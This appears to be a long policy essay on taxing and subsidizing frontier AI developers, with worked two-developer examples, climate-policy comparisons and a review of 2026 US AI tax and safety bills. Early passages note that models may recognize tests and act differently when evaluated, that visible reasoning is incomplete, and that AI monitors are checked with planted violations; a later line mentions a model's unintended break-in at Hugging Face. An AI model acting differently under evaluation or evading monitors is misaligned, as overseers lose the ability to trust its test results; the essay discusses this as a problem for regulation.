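Any policy that ties money to a safety test gives developers a reason to raise their scores in the cheapest way. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety benchmarks also correlate closely with general ability. A developer might therefore earn a discount on its levy by training a more capable model, which is roughly what the levy was meant to discourage.

Models may recognize a test, and some have generated text during an evaluation raising the possibility that they were being tested. An inspector can't assume that a model that suspects a test will behave as it would elsewhere. Reading the model's visible reasoning is only a partial check, because it can be incomplete.

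Unreliable testing most undermines levy discounts, customer credits and standards that are based on a model's test results. A subsidy for safety spending relies on the developer's accounts instead, so the developer may relabel other spending as safety. Public research requires judging the quality of a project but not the safety of a particular model. Liability depends least on testing, but it is least useful for disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

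Standards depend less on the model's behavior if they cover the safeguards around it, such as which computers its agents can reach, how the company protects its model files and whether a monitor can stop an agent. An inspector can try to break into the system or test the monitor with planted violations. The monitor may be an AI model too, and planted violations are harder for it to distinguish from real ones if they resemble the real work around them.

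A government that had to choose now could reasonably start by requiring every frontier developer to meet a minimum standard for these safeguards, backed by liability and compulsory insurance. Public research could then improve the methods the standard requires. If the government also wanted a subsidy, it could pay only for work by approved outside testers and security firms. Their invoices would be easier to check than a developer's own account of how it divides staff and computing between safety and capabilities, as long as the testers didn't get most of their income from that developer.

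## Set the rates together and check for conflicts

The safety subsidy, the levy on race spending and the cash-flow tax each suit one target, but the right rate for one can depend on the other two rates. Suppose the government has three targets for the two invented developers: total race spending of 30, a disaster risk of 6.25 percent and net revenue of 39. Without any policy, race spending is 56, the risk is 12.5 percent and revenue is zero.

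### Safety first, then pace, then revenue

The government starts with the 75 percent safety subsidy. As before, each developer then spends 15 on safety, the risk is 6.25 percent, total race spending is 60 and the subsidy costs 22.5.

The levy comes next. At a levy rate of t, total race spending is now 60/(1 + t), so a 100 percent levy cuts spending from 60 to 30 and raises 30 in revenue.

The cash-flow tax comes last. Each developer has an even chance of winning a prize worth 120 after allowing for disasters, or 60 on average. It spends 15 on racing, 15 on the levy and 3.75 on its own share of safety costs, which leaves a profit of 26.25. The two together make 52.5. The levy has already brought in 7.5 more than the subsidy costs, so the government needs another 31.5, which is 60 percent of 52.5:

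30 + 31.5 − 22.5 = 39

| Policies in force | Total race spending | Disaster risk | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Safety subsidy of 75% | 60 | 6.25% | −22.5 |
| Subsidy and race levy of 100% | 30 | 6.25% | 7.5 |
| Subsidy, levy and cash-flow tax of 60% | 30 | 6.25% | 39 |

This order works because safety spending in the example depends only on the subsidy, race spending depends on the subsidy and the levy, and revenue depends on all three policies. Each new rate therefore doesn't affect the targets already met, so the government can solve Tinbergen's equations one at a time.

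A government that ignored the subsidy when choosing the levy would start from race spending of 56 and set the levy at 86.7 percent to reduce it to 30. With the subsidy in force, that levy leaves race spending at 32.1 and net revenue at 36.9. The error is larger if the government starts with the tax. Developers make only 42 without any policy, so it would set the tax at 92.9 percent to collect 39. After adding the other two policies, it would collect 54.1. Separate offices that kept adjusting their own rates, as in Mundell's account, would correct these mistakes by the third round, but developers would face a different tax bill in each round.

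Before counting harm to outsiders, the developers and the government together have 60 under the full package, compared with 42 without it. They save 26 on racing, spend 16 more on safety and gain 8 because the prize is more likely to survive. The developers themselves have 21, down from 42.

The package also shows that the government may need an instrument for more than the target assigned to it. Without the levy, the tax would have to raise 61.5 to cover the subsidy and still leave 39, but the developers' profits are only 52.5. Whatever rates it sets, the government can't collect more than 60 and meet the other two targets without making developers lose money. Real revenue targets can also be too high to meet. Gordon and Patel doubt that any of the leading AI taxes could noticeably change the path of American federal debt, which official projections show rising from 101 percent of GDP to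 175 percent by 2056.

### What developers may deduct

The calculation assumes that developers can deduct the levy from their taxable profit. If they can't, a levy of 1 costs them the full 1, while a unit of race spending costs them only 0.4 after the 60 percent tax refund. The levy then affects their decisions as much as a deductible levy of 250 percent would. Race spending falls to 17.1, far below the target, and the government collects 51.9.

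The subsidy requires the opposite treatment. If a developer spends a dollar on safety, receives 75 cents from the government and still deducts the whole dollar, the deduction is worth another 60 cents. The developer gets back $1.35, so the more it spends on anything that qualifies, the more it gains. The law should let it deduct only the 25 cents that the subsidy doesn't cover.

Mistakes in classifying spending link the rates more closely, because the government can no longer choose the subsidy without knowing the levy. Suppose the tax office mistakes a tenth of safety spending for racing and charges the levy on it. Safety work then costs developers 0.35 per unit instead of 0.25, and the risk rises to 7.4 percent. The government can bring the risk back to its target by raising the subsidy to 85 percent. The extra subsidy costs 3, which the government gets back through the levy on safety work,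 so the other two rates can stay the same.

### How each instrument affects the other targets

The next table shows what happens when the government raises one rate by 10 percentage points and leaves the other two at their solution values. An asterisk marks an effect whose sign can depend on market structure.

| Instrument | Race spending | Disaster risk | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety subsidy | Up 0.5, because a safer prize is worth more | Down 1.4 points, because safety work costs developers less* | Down 9.0, because the government pays a larger share of more work |
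| Race levy | Down 1.4, because racing costs more | No change, because the levy doesn't apply to safety work* | Up 1.4, because the higher rate outweighs the smaller base |
| Cash-flow tax | No change, because it reduces gains and costs equally | No change, for the same reason* | Up 5.3, because the government takes more of the profit |

The asterisks matter if developers are short of cash. A subsidy or a tax refund then gives them more to spend on everything, while a levy leaves them with less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources raise the risk in a crowded race, so a subsidy that developers treated as general funds could do harm and a levy could make AGI safer.

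The required rates also depend on market structure. If a third identical developer joins and the government changes nothing, race spending rises from 30 to 39.4 and the risk rises to 7.7 percent. To meet the three targets again, the government needs a subsidy of 83 percent, a levy of 167 percent and a tax of 82 percent.

The zeros for the cash-flow tax depend on developers caring only about money. Suppose again that 24 of the 128 comes from untaxable motives such as power or prestige. The tax refunds then subsidize racing, and race spending at the original three rates is 38.7 instead of 30. The tax now affects all three targets, so the government can't set the rates one at a time, whatever the order. A subsidy of 62 percent, a levy of 206 percent and a tax of 74 percent would still meet all three targets. At these rates, the levy raises almost 62, and the tax pays out slightly more than it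 collects.

A government couldn't calculate such rates in advance, because it can't observe how much a founder values power. It could start with moderate rates and raise the levy if race spending didn't fall as expected.

### Does a levy that works stop raising money?

Gordon and Patel see a conflict between slowing AI and raising money. The table shows how far that conflict applies to the race levy when the safety subsidy is in force. The last column shows what a budget office would predict if it assumed that race spending stayed at 60.

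| Levy rate | Race spending | Levy revenue | Predicted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 200% | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 400% | 12 | 48 | 240 |

Revenue keeps rising as the levy rises, but more and more slowly. Developers here always spend a total of 60 on racing and the levy, so whatever they cut from racing goes to the government. The trade-off is therefore mild, but a budget based on the naive prediction would fall short by 30 at a 100 percent levy.

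Developers may respond more strongly than this, perhaps by moving research abroad. Suppose that doubling the price of racing cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. A levy of 41 percent then brings race spending down to 30, but it raises just 12.4. Raising the rate above 100 percent reduces revenue. In this case Gordon and Patel are right that a levy can't do both jobs well.

The cash-flow tax makes up the lost revenue. When developers pay less in levy, they have more profit, a combined 70.1 in this case, and a 70 percent tax on that profit brings net revenue back to 39. The government can therefore set the levy by its effect on race spending alone and adjust the tax afterwards. A finance ministry that set the levy by its receipts would choose a rate of 100 percent here, which would cut race spending to 15, half the target.

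Gordon and Patel also note that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A levy on the money spent on racing loses less of its base than a levy per unit of computing, because a developer that needs fewer chips for one experiment can spend the savings on another.

### A cap and a levy on the same race

If the government has already capped racing, adding a levy may not change the pace. Suppose it keeps the 75 percent safety subsidy but uses permits to limit race spending to 30. The last unit of racing is worth 2 to a developer and costs 1, so a permit is worth 1. If the government now adds a 50 percent levy, developers will pay only 0.5 for a permit, but they will still use all 30.

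If permits are auctioned, the levy raises no net revenue, because the government collects 15 from it and loses 15 at the auction. If permits are free, the government collects 15 that developers would otherwise have kept. That may be worth doing, but it taxes rents without slowing the race. The levy slows the race only if it exceeds the permit price, which is 100 percent here. A levy of 150 percent cuts race spending to 24 and makes the permits worthless.

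A lower levy can still be useful as insurance against a smaller prize. If the prize is half as large as expected, developers will spend only about 29 on racing and the cap won't restrict them, but a 50 percent levy would cut that spending to about 19. Whether this reduction is worthwhile depends on how harmful racing still is below the cap. If the government mainly needs to prevent very fast development, auctioned permits are enough and the levy only adds paperwork.

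Policies for local problems can also interfere with a levy. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio tariff that makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects other electricity customers from paying for unneeded power lines. But a developer that idles its chips saves little on electricity, so a levy on all computing would have to be higher to have the same effect. A levy on capabilities research avoids most of this conflict, since the developer can use the same chips and power to serve its own customers.

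### Safety money that depends on racing

Reserving a levy's revenue for safety, as its supporters may want, would make the safety budget depend on developers continuing to race. In the example, a levy of 60 percent would exactly cover the 22.5 that the subsidy costs, but it would leave race spending at 37.5.

Suppose governments later agree on a cap with free permits that cuts race spending to 5. Even a 100 percent levy would then raise only 5, while the safety subsidy would still cost 22.5. An agency that relied on the levy would have to cut its safety work just as the slower pace gave that work more time to succeed. Its staff and grant recipients would also have a financial reason to oppose the agreement.

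The argument for earmarking is that safety work may otherwise get no money. Faivre and Cen say that many oversight proposals lack funding and that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts. They see a tax on the sector as a steady source of money. A legislature can also cut a general grant more quietly than it can divert a tax it promised to safety.

Earmarking part of the cash-flow tax would keep that promise without tying it to race spending. When race spending falls from 30 to 5 under the cap, developers' combined profit rises from 52.5 to 102.5, and a 60 percent tax raises 61.5. Net revenue increases to 44 even though the levy brings in little. But the tax pays refunds while developers are investing and collects most of its revenue later, so a safety agency would need a fixed budget for several years, which the government could fund from general revenue or by borrowing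 against the tax.

### When the state owns shares

Faivre and Cen note that Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would use its stock tax to start a public investment fund. If the fund owned half of Anthropic at the company's listing value of $1.5 trillion, a rule that cut the share price by 10 percent would cost the fund $75 billion on paper. The government might therefore hesitate to adopt the rule, and voters who expected dividends might oppose it.

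A profit tax creates some of the same temptation, since a government that takes 60 percent of profits also gains when developers do well. Owning shares makes the temptation stronger because share prices react immediately to a proposed rule, while the lost tax revenue may be years away.

Whether owning shares gives the state a reason to speed up the race depends on which developers it invests in. If it owns equal stakes in both developers in the hypothetical example, it gains when both slow down, because they waste less on racing. The danger is greatest when the state owns shares in domestic developers that compete with foreign ones, because it profits from helping them win.

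Non-voting shares would keep the government out of company decisions, but they wouldn't remove its interest in the share price. It would help more to have the shares held by an independent fund with no role in regulation and no duty to report short-term gains. The fund could also gradually exchange its AI shares for a broad portfolio. It would then lose money if an AI disaster damaged the rest of the economy, so its interests would be closer to the public's.

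### Safety rules that drive out competitors

A safety rule can raise rents if it has large fixed costs, such as secure buildings or a permanent testing team. With no other policy, three identical developers make about 6.5 each. Suppose a rule costs each of them 10, regardless of size. All three would lose money if they stayed, so one leaves. The other two then make 11 each after paying for the rule, more than they made before it.

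The exit also reduces race spending from 72 to 56 and the risk of disaster from 15.3 to 12.5 percent, even if the rule itself makes nobody safer. A government concerned only with those targets might welcome the exit, but the exit also reduces competition.

Rules that cost some firms more than others have a similar effect even when no firm leaves. In Tsoy's model, if two firms have moderately similar products and unit costs of 0.2 each, raising one firm's cost to 0.4 increases the other's profit by 17 percent. If the products are nearly identical (0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1), the increase is 45 percent. A large company may therefore support a rule that is expensive for everyone but harder for its smaller rivals to afford.

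The government could reduce the fixed cost by running shared test facilities or by applying the strictest requirements only to the largest projects. It can't waive the rule for every small developer, because a small company with a dangerous model can cause a disaster. The cash-flow tax can collect the extra rent, though it won't restore competition.

The government should also recalculate its rates when a developer leaves. If it kept the 83 percent subsidy and 167 percent levy that suited three developers, the remaining two would spend only 22.8 on racing, and the risk would be 5.1 percent. Development would be safer and slower than the government wanted, and would cost more than it had judged worthwhile.

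### What climate policy shows about packages

Nobody has tried a package like this on AI developers, but economists have studied combinations of climate policies for decades. In *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, Fischer and Newell (2008) modeled American electricity generation over two periods of 5 and 20 years. Companies in the model can burn coal or gas, or use renewable sources that become cheaper with research and experience. Fischer and Newell compared six policies, each strong enough to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 4.8 percent.

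| Policy used alone | Cost compared with an emissions price |
|---|---|
| Emissions price of $7 per ton | 1.00 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | 1.41 |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 1.61 |
| Minimum share of renewable electricity | 2.04 |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewable energy research | 12.49 |

An emissions price is the cheapest policy because it encourages companies to switch from coal to gas, customers to save electricity and renewable producers to expand. A research subsidy does none of these things directly. It has to cover 88 percent of research costs and increase research more than fortyfold, and emissions still fall by only 0.4 percent in the first period. Its cost ranges from about 3.5 to 44 times that of an emissions price, depending on the assumptions, but it is the most expensive policy in every variation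 Fischer and Newell tried.

The same kind of subsidy works well as part of a package. Companies in the model capture only half the value of their research, because others copy it, so the best research subsidy is 50 percent. Fischer and Newell combined this with a small subsidy for renewable production, which rewards learning from experience. The emissions price needed for the same 4.8 percent cut then fell from $7.00 to $4.50 per ton. Not counting climate benefits, the policy went from costing $240 million a year to producing a gain of $40 million. The emissions price still accounted for most of the reduction in emissions.

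This supports setting the separate instruments together and relying mainly on the most direct one for each problem. It also suggests that public safety research alone would be a slow way to deal with an immediate AI risk.

The comparison fails in an important way, however, because a safety subsidy for the two AI developers raises the levy that the government needs, from 86.7 to 100 percent, by making the prize safer and so more attractive to race for. Research on renewable energy lowers the emissions price needed, because it makes it cheaper to stop burning coal. A government that copied the climate result and reduced its levy after introducing the subsidy would make racing worse. Fischer and Newell also assume many competing electricity producers that take prices as given, whereas a few AI developers watch and react to each other. Their 4.8 percent cut is also small compared with halving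 a race.

The European Union's Emissions Trading System caps total emissions from power plants, factories and some flights, and companies trade permits to emit. If one country closes a coal plant, its owner needs fewer permits. Because the total is fixed, the permit price falls and other companies use the spare permits. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

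Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, separate it from leakage, which occurs when production moves to another country inside the system even at an unchanged permit price. Their formula for the effect of a national measure is

total cut = (1 − leakage) × (1 − waterbed) × local cut

The waterbed effect is 1 under a fixed cap and 0 under a carbon tax. Suppose a country's extra carbon fee cuts its own emissions by 10 million tons, but the country then imports electricity whose production emits 5 million tons. Leakage is 0.5, so total emissions fall by 5 million tons under a tax and not at all under a fixed cap. If leakage is greater than 1, the fee can increase total emissions. Support for renewable energy usually has negative leakage because it replaces imported electricity, so it can cut total emissions by more than it cuts local emissions.

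Between 2013 and 2020, Britain charged its power plants a fee of £18 per ton on top of the European permit price. Perino and colleagues say the fee greatly reduced British emissions from electricity, but that reduction alone doesn't show how much the fee reduced Europe's total emissions.

The European cap has not been completely fixed since a 2018 reform. A reserve absorbs surplus permits and cancels some of them. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania gives an example in which the system cancels four of every ten extra unused permits. The waterbed effect is then 0.6, so the fee that cuts total emissions by 5 million tons under a tax would cut them by 2 million under the cap.

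These rules can change while national policies are in force. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that the reserve has cancelled more than 3 billion permits since 2023. Under a deal reached in October 2026, it will cancel only what it holds above 700 million, up from 400 million. The European Parliament backed the deal in November, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The European Commission also wants to halve the rate at which the reserve absorbs surplus permits, from 24 percent to 12, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). A slower rate would probably strengthen the waterbed effect, so a country that closes coal plants could reduce total emissions by less than it had planned.

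An AI cap could have the same problem. Suppose a national cap holds the two developers' race spending at 30, and one developer's home state adds a 50 percent levy. That developer cuts its spending from 15 to about 13, and its rival buys the spare permits and raises its own spending to about 17, so the total stays at 30. If the country used a 100 percent levy instead of a cap, the state's levy would reduce total race spending from 30 to about 27. A national law with a cap should cancel permits when a state takes further measures, or make clear that those measures serve other purposes.

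AI permits would also have some difficulties that carbon permits don't. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and power plants can measure it fairly accurately. But a unit of race spending may be much more dangerous at a developer with poor safeguards. Moving spending between developers also changes who is likely to win, which could matter more to the public than the total amount spent.

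Governments still have good reasons to combine policies that seem to overlap. Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, argue that several instruments can be the best choice when a government can correct only some market failures at a time, or when it faces constraints, which are often political. If legislators insist on a loose cap of 40 for the two AI developers, a permit is worth 0.5, and a levy of 100 percent would bring race spending down to 30, which the cap alone can't do. The case for the levy would be weaker if the cap were already 30.

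Climate policy has also had more time for corrections than AI policy may get. The European system's last major revision took from 2021 to 2023, and the Commission's latest proposals still have to go through negotiations. Frontier developers can release several generations of models during a revision that long. Legislators could instead fix the three targets and a permitted range for each rate, then let an agency adjust the rates every few months.

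## Judge current bills and cope with a missing instrument

None of the main American proposals of 2026 has an instrument for each of the three targets. The tax proposals come from members of Congress who want money for workers or a public share of AI wealth, and the safety bills raise money only through fines. The table compares their likely effects.

| Proposal | Sponsors' stated purpose | Rents | Racing | Safety |
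|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders stock tax | Share AI wealth and give the public a say | Collects a large part | Little effect if investors believe it won't return | Little effect on the same condition |
| Casar token tax | Create jobs as AI displaces workers | Raises money, but not from rents in particular | Slows it slightly | Weakens it slightly |
| Warren electricity fee | Pay for health care, jobs and education | Raises money, but not from rents in particular | Slows it slightly | May weaken it slightly |
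| Wyden data center taxes | Help people harmed by AI's economic effects | Raises money, partly from profitable cloud companies | Slows it slightly | May weaken it slightly |
| SAFE AI Act | Protect the public from dangerous models | May increase them | Can limit it directly | Strengthens it |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal oversight of frontier AI | Little effect | Can halt one model for a time | Strengthens it somewhat |
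| MONITOR Act | Oversight of the most advanced AI | May increase them | Delays releases more than research | Strengthens it |

None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Every unfinished bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

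### Taxes meant for workers and public wealth

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), which Senator Sanders introduced in June, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time tax. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies it would tax. An independent board would oversee the fund and pay the public 5 percent of the fund's value each year. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates of about $7 trillion for the fund and $1,000 per person for the first payment. For half the stock to be worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion combined, more than nine times Anthropic's value at its listing. Either the tax would reach many more companies than those three, or the estimate is too high.

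The fund would also struggle to pay the dividend out of developers' earnings, so it would have to sell shares every year. A 5 percent dividend on a half share of Anthropic would be $37.5 billion a year, while the company's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion before costs.

Sanders's bill would collect more of the rents than any other proposal here. A stock tax would slow the race and weaken safety if investors expected it to be repeated, but not if they believed it was final. The fund's votes might matter more than the tax. As an owner of several rivals, the fund would gain from a slower race, and it would have nearly enough votes to slow it. But Sanders's main concern is the loss of tens of millions of jobs, so the board might use its votes to protect jobs instead.

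Representative Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) followed in August. A developer would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more, and both rates would rise as unemployment rose above 5 percent. The token charge is higher only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, which could happen at a company that gives away much of its service. The money would support a new Work Protection Administration and jobs in fields such as child care and construction, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

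Wamhoff and colleagues warn that AI companies define their own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts at different companies. Casar's bill avoids much of this problem by taxing the tokens' value, with revenue as an alternative base. But neither token value nor revenue tracks rents. If all of OpenAI's $10 billion in third-quarter revenue had been taxable, the company would have owed at least $300 million despite its large loss.

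Suppose the winner in the two-developer example spends half its revenue serving customers. A 3 percent tax on revenue then takes 6 percent of the prize. Race spending falls from 56 to 52, and the risk of disaster rises from 12.5 to 12.9 percent. These effects are small, but it would be unfair to call the bill a failure for that reason. Casar wants to pay for jobs, and a rate that rises with unemployment suits that purpose. The same rate would be a poor way to slow racing, since the pace of development can double while unemployment stays low.

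Senator Warren proposed a fee on data centers' electricity in an op-ed in *Time*. A similar tax in Representative Andrea Salinas's bill (H.R. 10102) gives some idea of the scale. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as housing and public lands. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million. A developer that used ten of them would owe less than $0.9 billion, or about 2 percent of Anthropic's annual bill for computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. Neither tax would slow a race much, although either could help with strained power grids. Wamhoff and colleagues note that lawmakers would also have to deal with data centers that generate their own power, which utilities don't monitor.

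In an August white paper, Senator Ron Wyden proposed ending several tax breaks for data centers, including the immediate write-off of equipment, and taxing their operators' gross receipts. He wants to help people harmed by AI's economic changes, and planned a discussion draft for the autumn. His plan could apply to profitable companies that supply the developers. Ramzanali calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all for data centers.

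A tax on gross receipts, however, takes money even from operators that make a loss. It also favors a developer like Google that runs its own data centers, unless the law counts the computing a company supplies to itself. Casar's bill covers some dealings between affiliated companies, which should limit this problem. The Tax Foundation, which Leddy quotes, objects that Wyden's plan doesn't cover data centers abroad and could send investment there. It would rather tax the resulting profits, which is also the better way to collect rents.

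### Bills on safety and release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main safety bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Maloy is a Republican, which makes the draft the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties,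 which seems to describe the break-in at Hugging Face.

SAFE is the only one of these bills aimed at the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow or the inputs it uses to develop them. Limits on inputs are more practical because measures of capability are still too imprecise to settle a dispute, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

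Suppose CAISI uses these powers to limit each of the two invented developers to 15 of race spending and require 15 of safety spending from each. Total race spending is then 30 and the risk of disaster is 6.25 percent, the same as under the full package of levy, subsidy and cash-flow tax. But the government collects nothing, and the developers' combined profit rises to 60, from 42 without any policy. SAFE could therefore increase rents while addressing racing and safety underinvestment. Congress could correct this later with a 65 percent cash-flow tax, which would raise the 39 that the government wants without changing the pace or the risk.

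The delay is a more serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would be eight times as high by then.

The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have CAISI track how AI systems develop their successors. Tracking would give CAISI its own figures to use when setting SAFE's limits, though it wouldn't slow anyone down.

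The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began in July with six sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call this version the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

The July version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers to judge whether the developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had checked proved unsafe, unless it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems, even though the developers are their clients.

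The definition of an acceptable level is less helpful because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $1 billion in benefits and $100 million in expected harm, and a $10 million test would prevent $30 million of that harm. The model passes without the test, so the developer can go on underinvesting. A better rule would require every measure that costs less than the harm it prevents.

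The July version would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. An order could stop a dangerous model, but its developer's rivals could keep racing. Fines would reach $10 million a day for defying an order and $1 million a day for an ordinary violation. A single ordinary violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's computing bill.

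Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 to oversee "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give them a strong reason to satisfy the testers but do little to slow research, because a developer could still use an unapproved model internally to build the next one unless another rule prevented it. If approval costs a small developer as much as a large one, licensing could also reduce competition and raise rents.

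### Why packages arrive incomplete

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Budget reconciliation lets some bills pass by a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule, a provision generally has to change federal spending or revenue, and that change can't be merely incidental to some other purpose. In 2017, for example, Congress used reconciliation to cut the tax penalty for going without health insurance to zero but left the legal requirement to have insurance in place.

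A profit tax, a levy on race spending and a refundable credit for safety work could probably pass through reconciliation, but safety standards, release licenses and limits on capability growth probably could not. Even a levy might fail if it were so high that nobody would pay it, because it would raise no money. None of the main tax proposals includes a charge aimed at capabilities research, because their sponsors have other purposes, not because of the limits of reconciliation.

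Committees also divide the work. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees, neither of which writes tax law. A sponsor who wants a bill to advance has good reason to choose an instrument that a friendly committee controls, even if another instrument would address the problem more directly.

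Reconciliation may not help much in 2027. Hashim and colleagues write that Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but a tax bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A safety bill with Republican support might therefore pass before a tax bill, even though the tax bill needs fewer votes in the Senate. That order would suit the example, where the government sets safety and pace first and then adjusts the profit tax.

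### Which agency should have which target

Even a complete package would divide powers among agencies. The Treasury collects taxes, the Commerce Department would test models and limit their development, and the Labor Department would run Casar's jobs programs. Mundell's rule pairs each agency with the target it can influence most, relative to its influence on the other targets. If Commerce gets the powers in SAFE, it should be responsible for both pace and safety, with a separate instrument for each, and the Treasury should be responsible for revenue. Jobs are a fourth target, and the Labor Department needs its own instrument for them.

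An agency needs staff to carry out its responsibilities. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million, and Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in less than four hours. An earlier proposal would authorize $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government pay scale, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Congress can also fund an agency through reconciliation, as it did in 2022 when it gave the Internal Revenue Service about $80 billion.

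Some instruments need two agencies. The Treasury could pay a safety credit but has no expertise in judging safety work, so CAISI would have to certify the work. The tax credit for restoring historic buildings already works like this, with the National Park Service approving the restoration and the tax authorities handling the credit.

The White House can do some things without Congress. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. But only Congress can create a tax, so the White House can't supply the missing one by executive action.

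### Doing without a compute levy

Suppose Congress passes a tax and a safety subsidy, but no levy on racing and no power to cap it. The government still wants race spending of 30, a disaster risk of 6.25 percent and net revenue of 39 from the two invented developers. It can slow the race with a windfall tax that allows no deductions, as long as it also offsets the harm this tax does to safety.

At a rate of 50 percent, the prize of 128 is worth 64 after tax. An extra unit of safety is then worth 32/(1 + q)² to each developer. To make them choose q = 15, the government has to reduce the cost of that unit to 32/16², or 0.125, which takes a subsidy of 87.5 percent. Winning is now worth 60 on average. Each developer spends a quarter of that on racing, so total race spending is 30. The tax raises 60 and the subsidy costs 26.25:

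net revenue = 0.5 × 120 − 0.875 × 30 = 33.75

Pace and safety are on target, but revenue is 5.25 short. The government can't make up the difference with these two instruments, because it has to set the tax rate to meet the pace target and the subsidy to meet the safety target.

The windfall tax replaces both the levy and the cash-flow tax, but the government can't set their effects separately. Combined with the 87.5 percent subsidy, it gives developers the same incentives as a 100 percent levy, a 75 percent safety subsidy and a 50 percent cash-flow tax. The full package had the same levy and safety subsidy but a 60 percent cash-flow tax. The government can choose the cash-flow tax rate freely if it has a levy, but without one, the windfall tax rate that slows the race also determines how much rent the government collects.

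The next table compares ways to manage with different instruments missing.

| Instruments available | Total race spending | Disaster risk | Net revenue | Developers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 75%, levy of 100%, cash-flow tax of 60% | 30 | 6.25% | 39 | 21 |
| Windfall tax of 50%, subsidy of 87.5% | 30 | 6.25% | 33.75 | 26.25 |
| Windfall tax of 54.7%, subsidy of 88.7% | 27.2 | 6.25% | 39 | 23.8 |
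| Windfall tax of 43.75% only | 30 | 16.7% | 46.7 | 20 |
| Cap of 30 and safety standard of 15, no taxes | 30 | 6.25% | 0 | 60 |

In the third row, the government insists on its revenue and accepts a slower pace than it wanted. It shouldn't give up the safety subsidy to save money, because in the fourth row, where it does, revenue is higher but the risk of disaster is more than two and a half times the target.

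When a government has to miss one target, it should usually miss the revenue target. It can raise the missing 5.25 from some other tax, but it can slow the AI race only in the AI industry. If raising a dollar costs society $1.30, as in the carbon tax example, the replacement tax wastes about 1.6, which is a modest loss for keeping pace and safety where the government wants them. The argument is weaker if AI has shrunk the rest of the tax base and left the government dependent on AI revenue.

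The missing levy also changes which agency should handle which target. The Treasury's windfall tax is now the only instrument that can slow the race without making AI less safe overall, so the Treasury should use it to meet the target for race spending, while CAISI adjusts the safety subsidy to meet the target for risk. If the Treasury moves first, it sets the tax at 43.75 percent, and CAISI responds with a subsidy of 85.9 percent. One more round brings them to 49.8 and 87.4 percent, almost exactly the rates that meet both targets. If the Treasury had to meet the safety target instead, its first step would be to quadruple the winner's prize.

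The size of the subsidy is a weakness, because developers pay only an eighth of the cost of anything they can call safety work. If they mislabeled a fifth of their race spending as safety work, total race spending would rise to about 36 and net revenue would fall to about 27. CAISI would need to audit claims carefully or pay only for work by approved outsiders.

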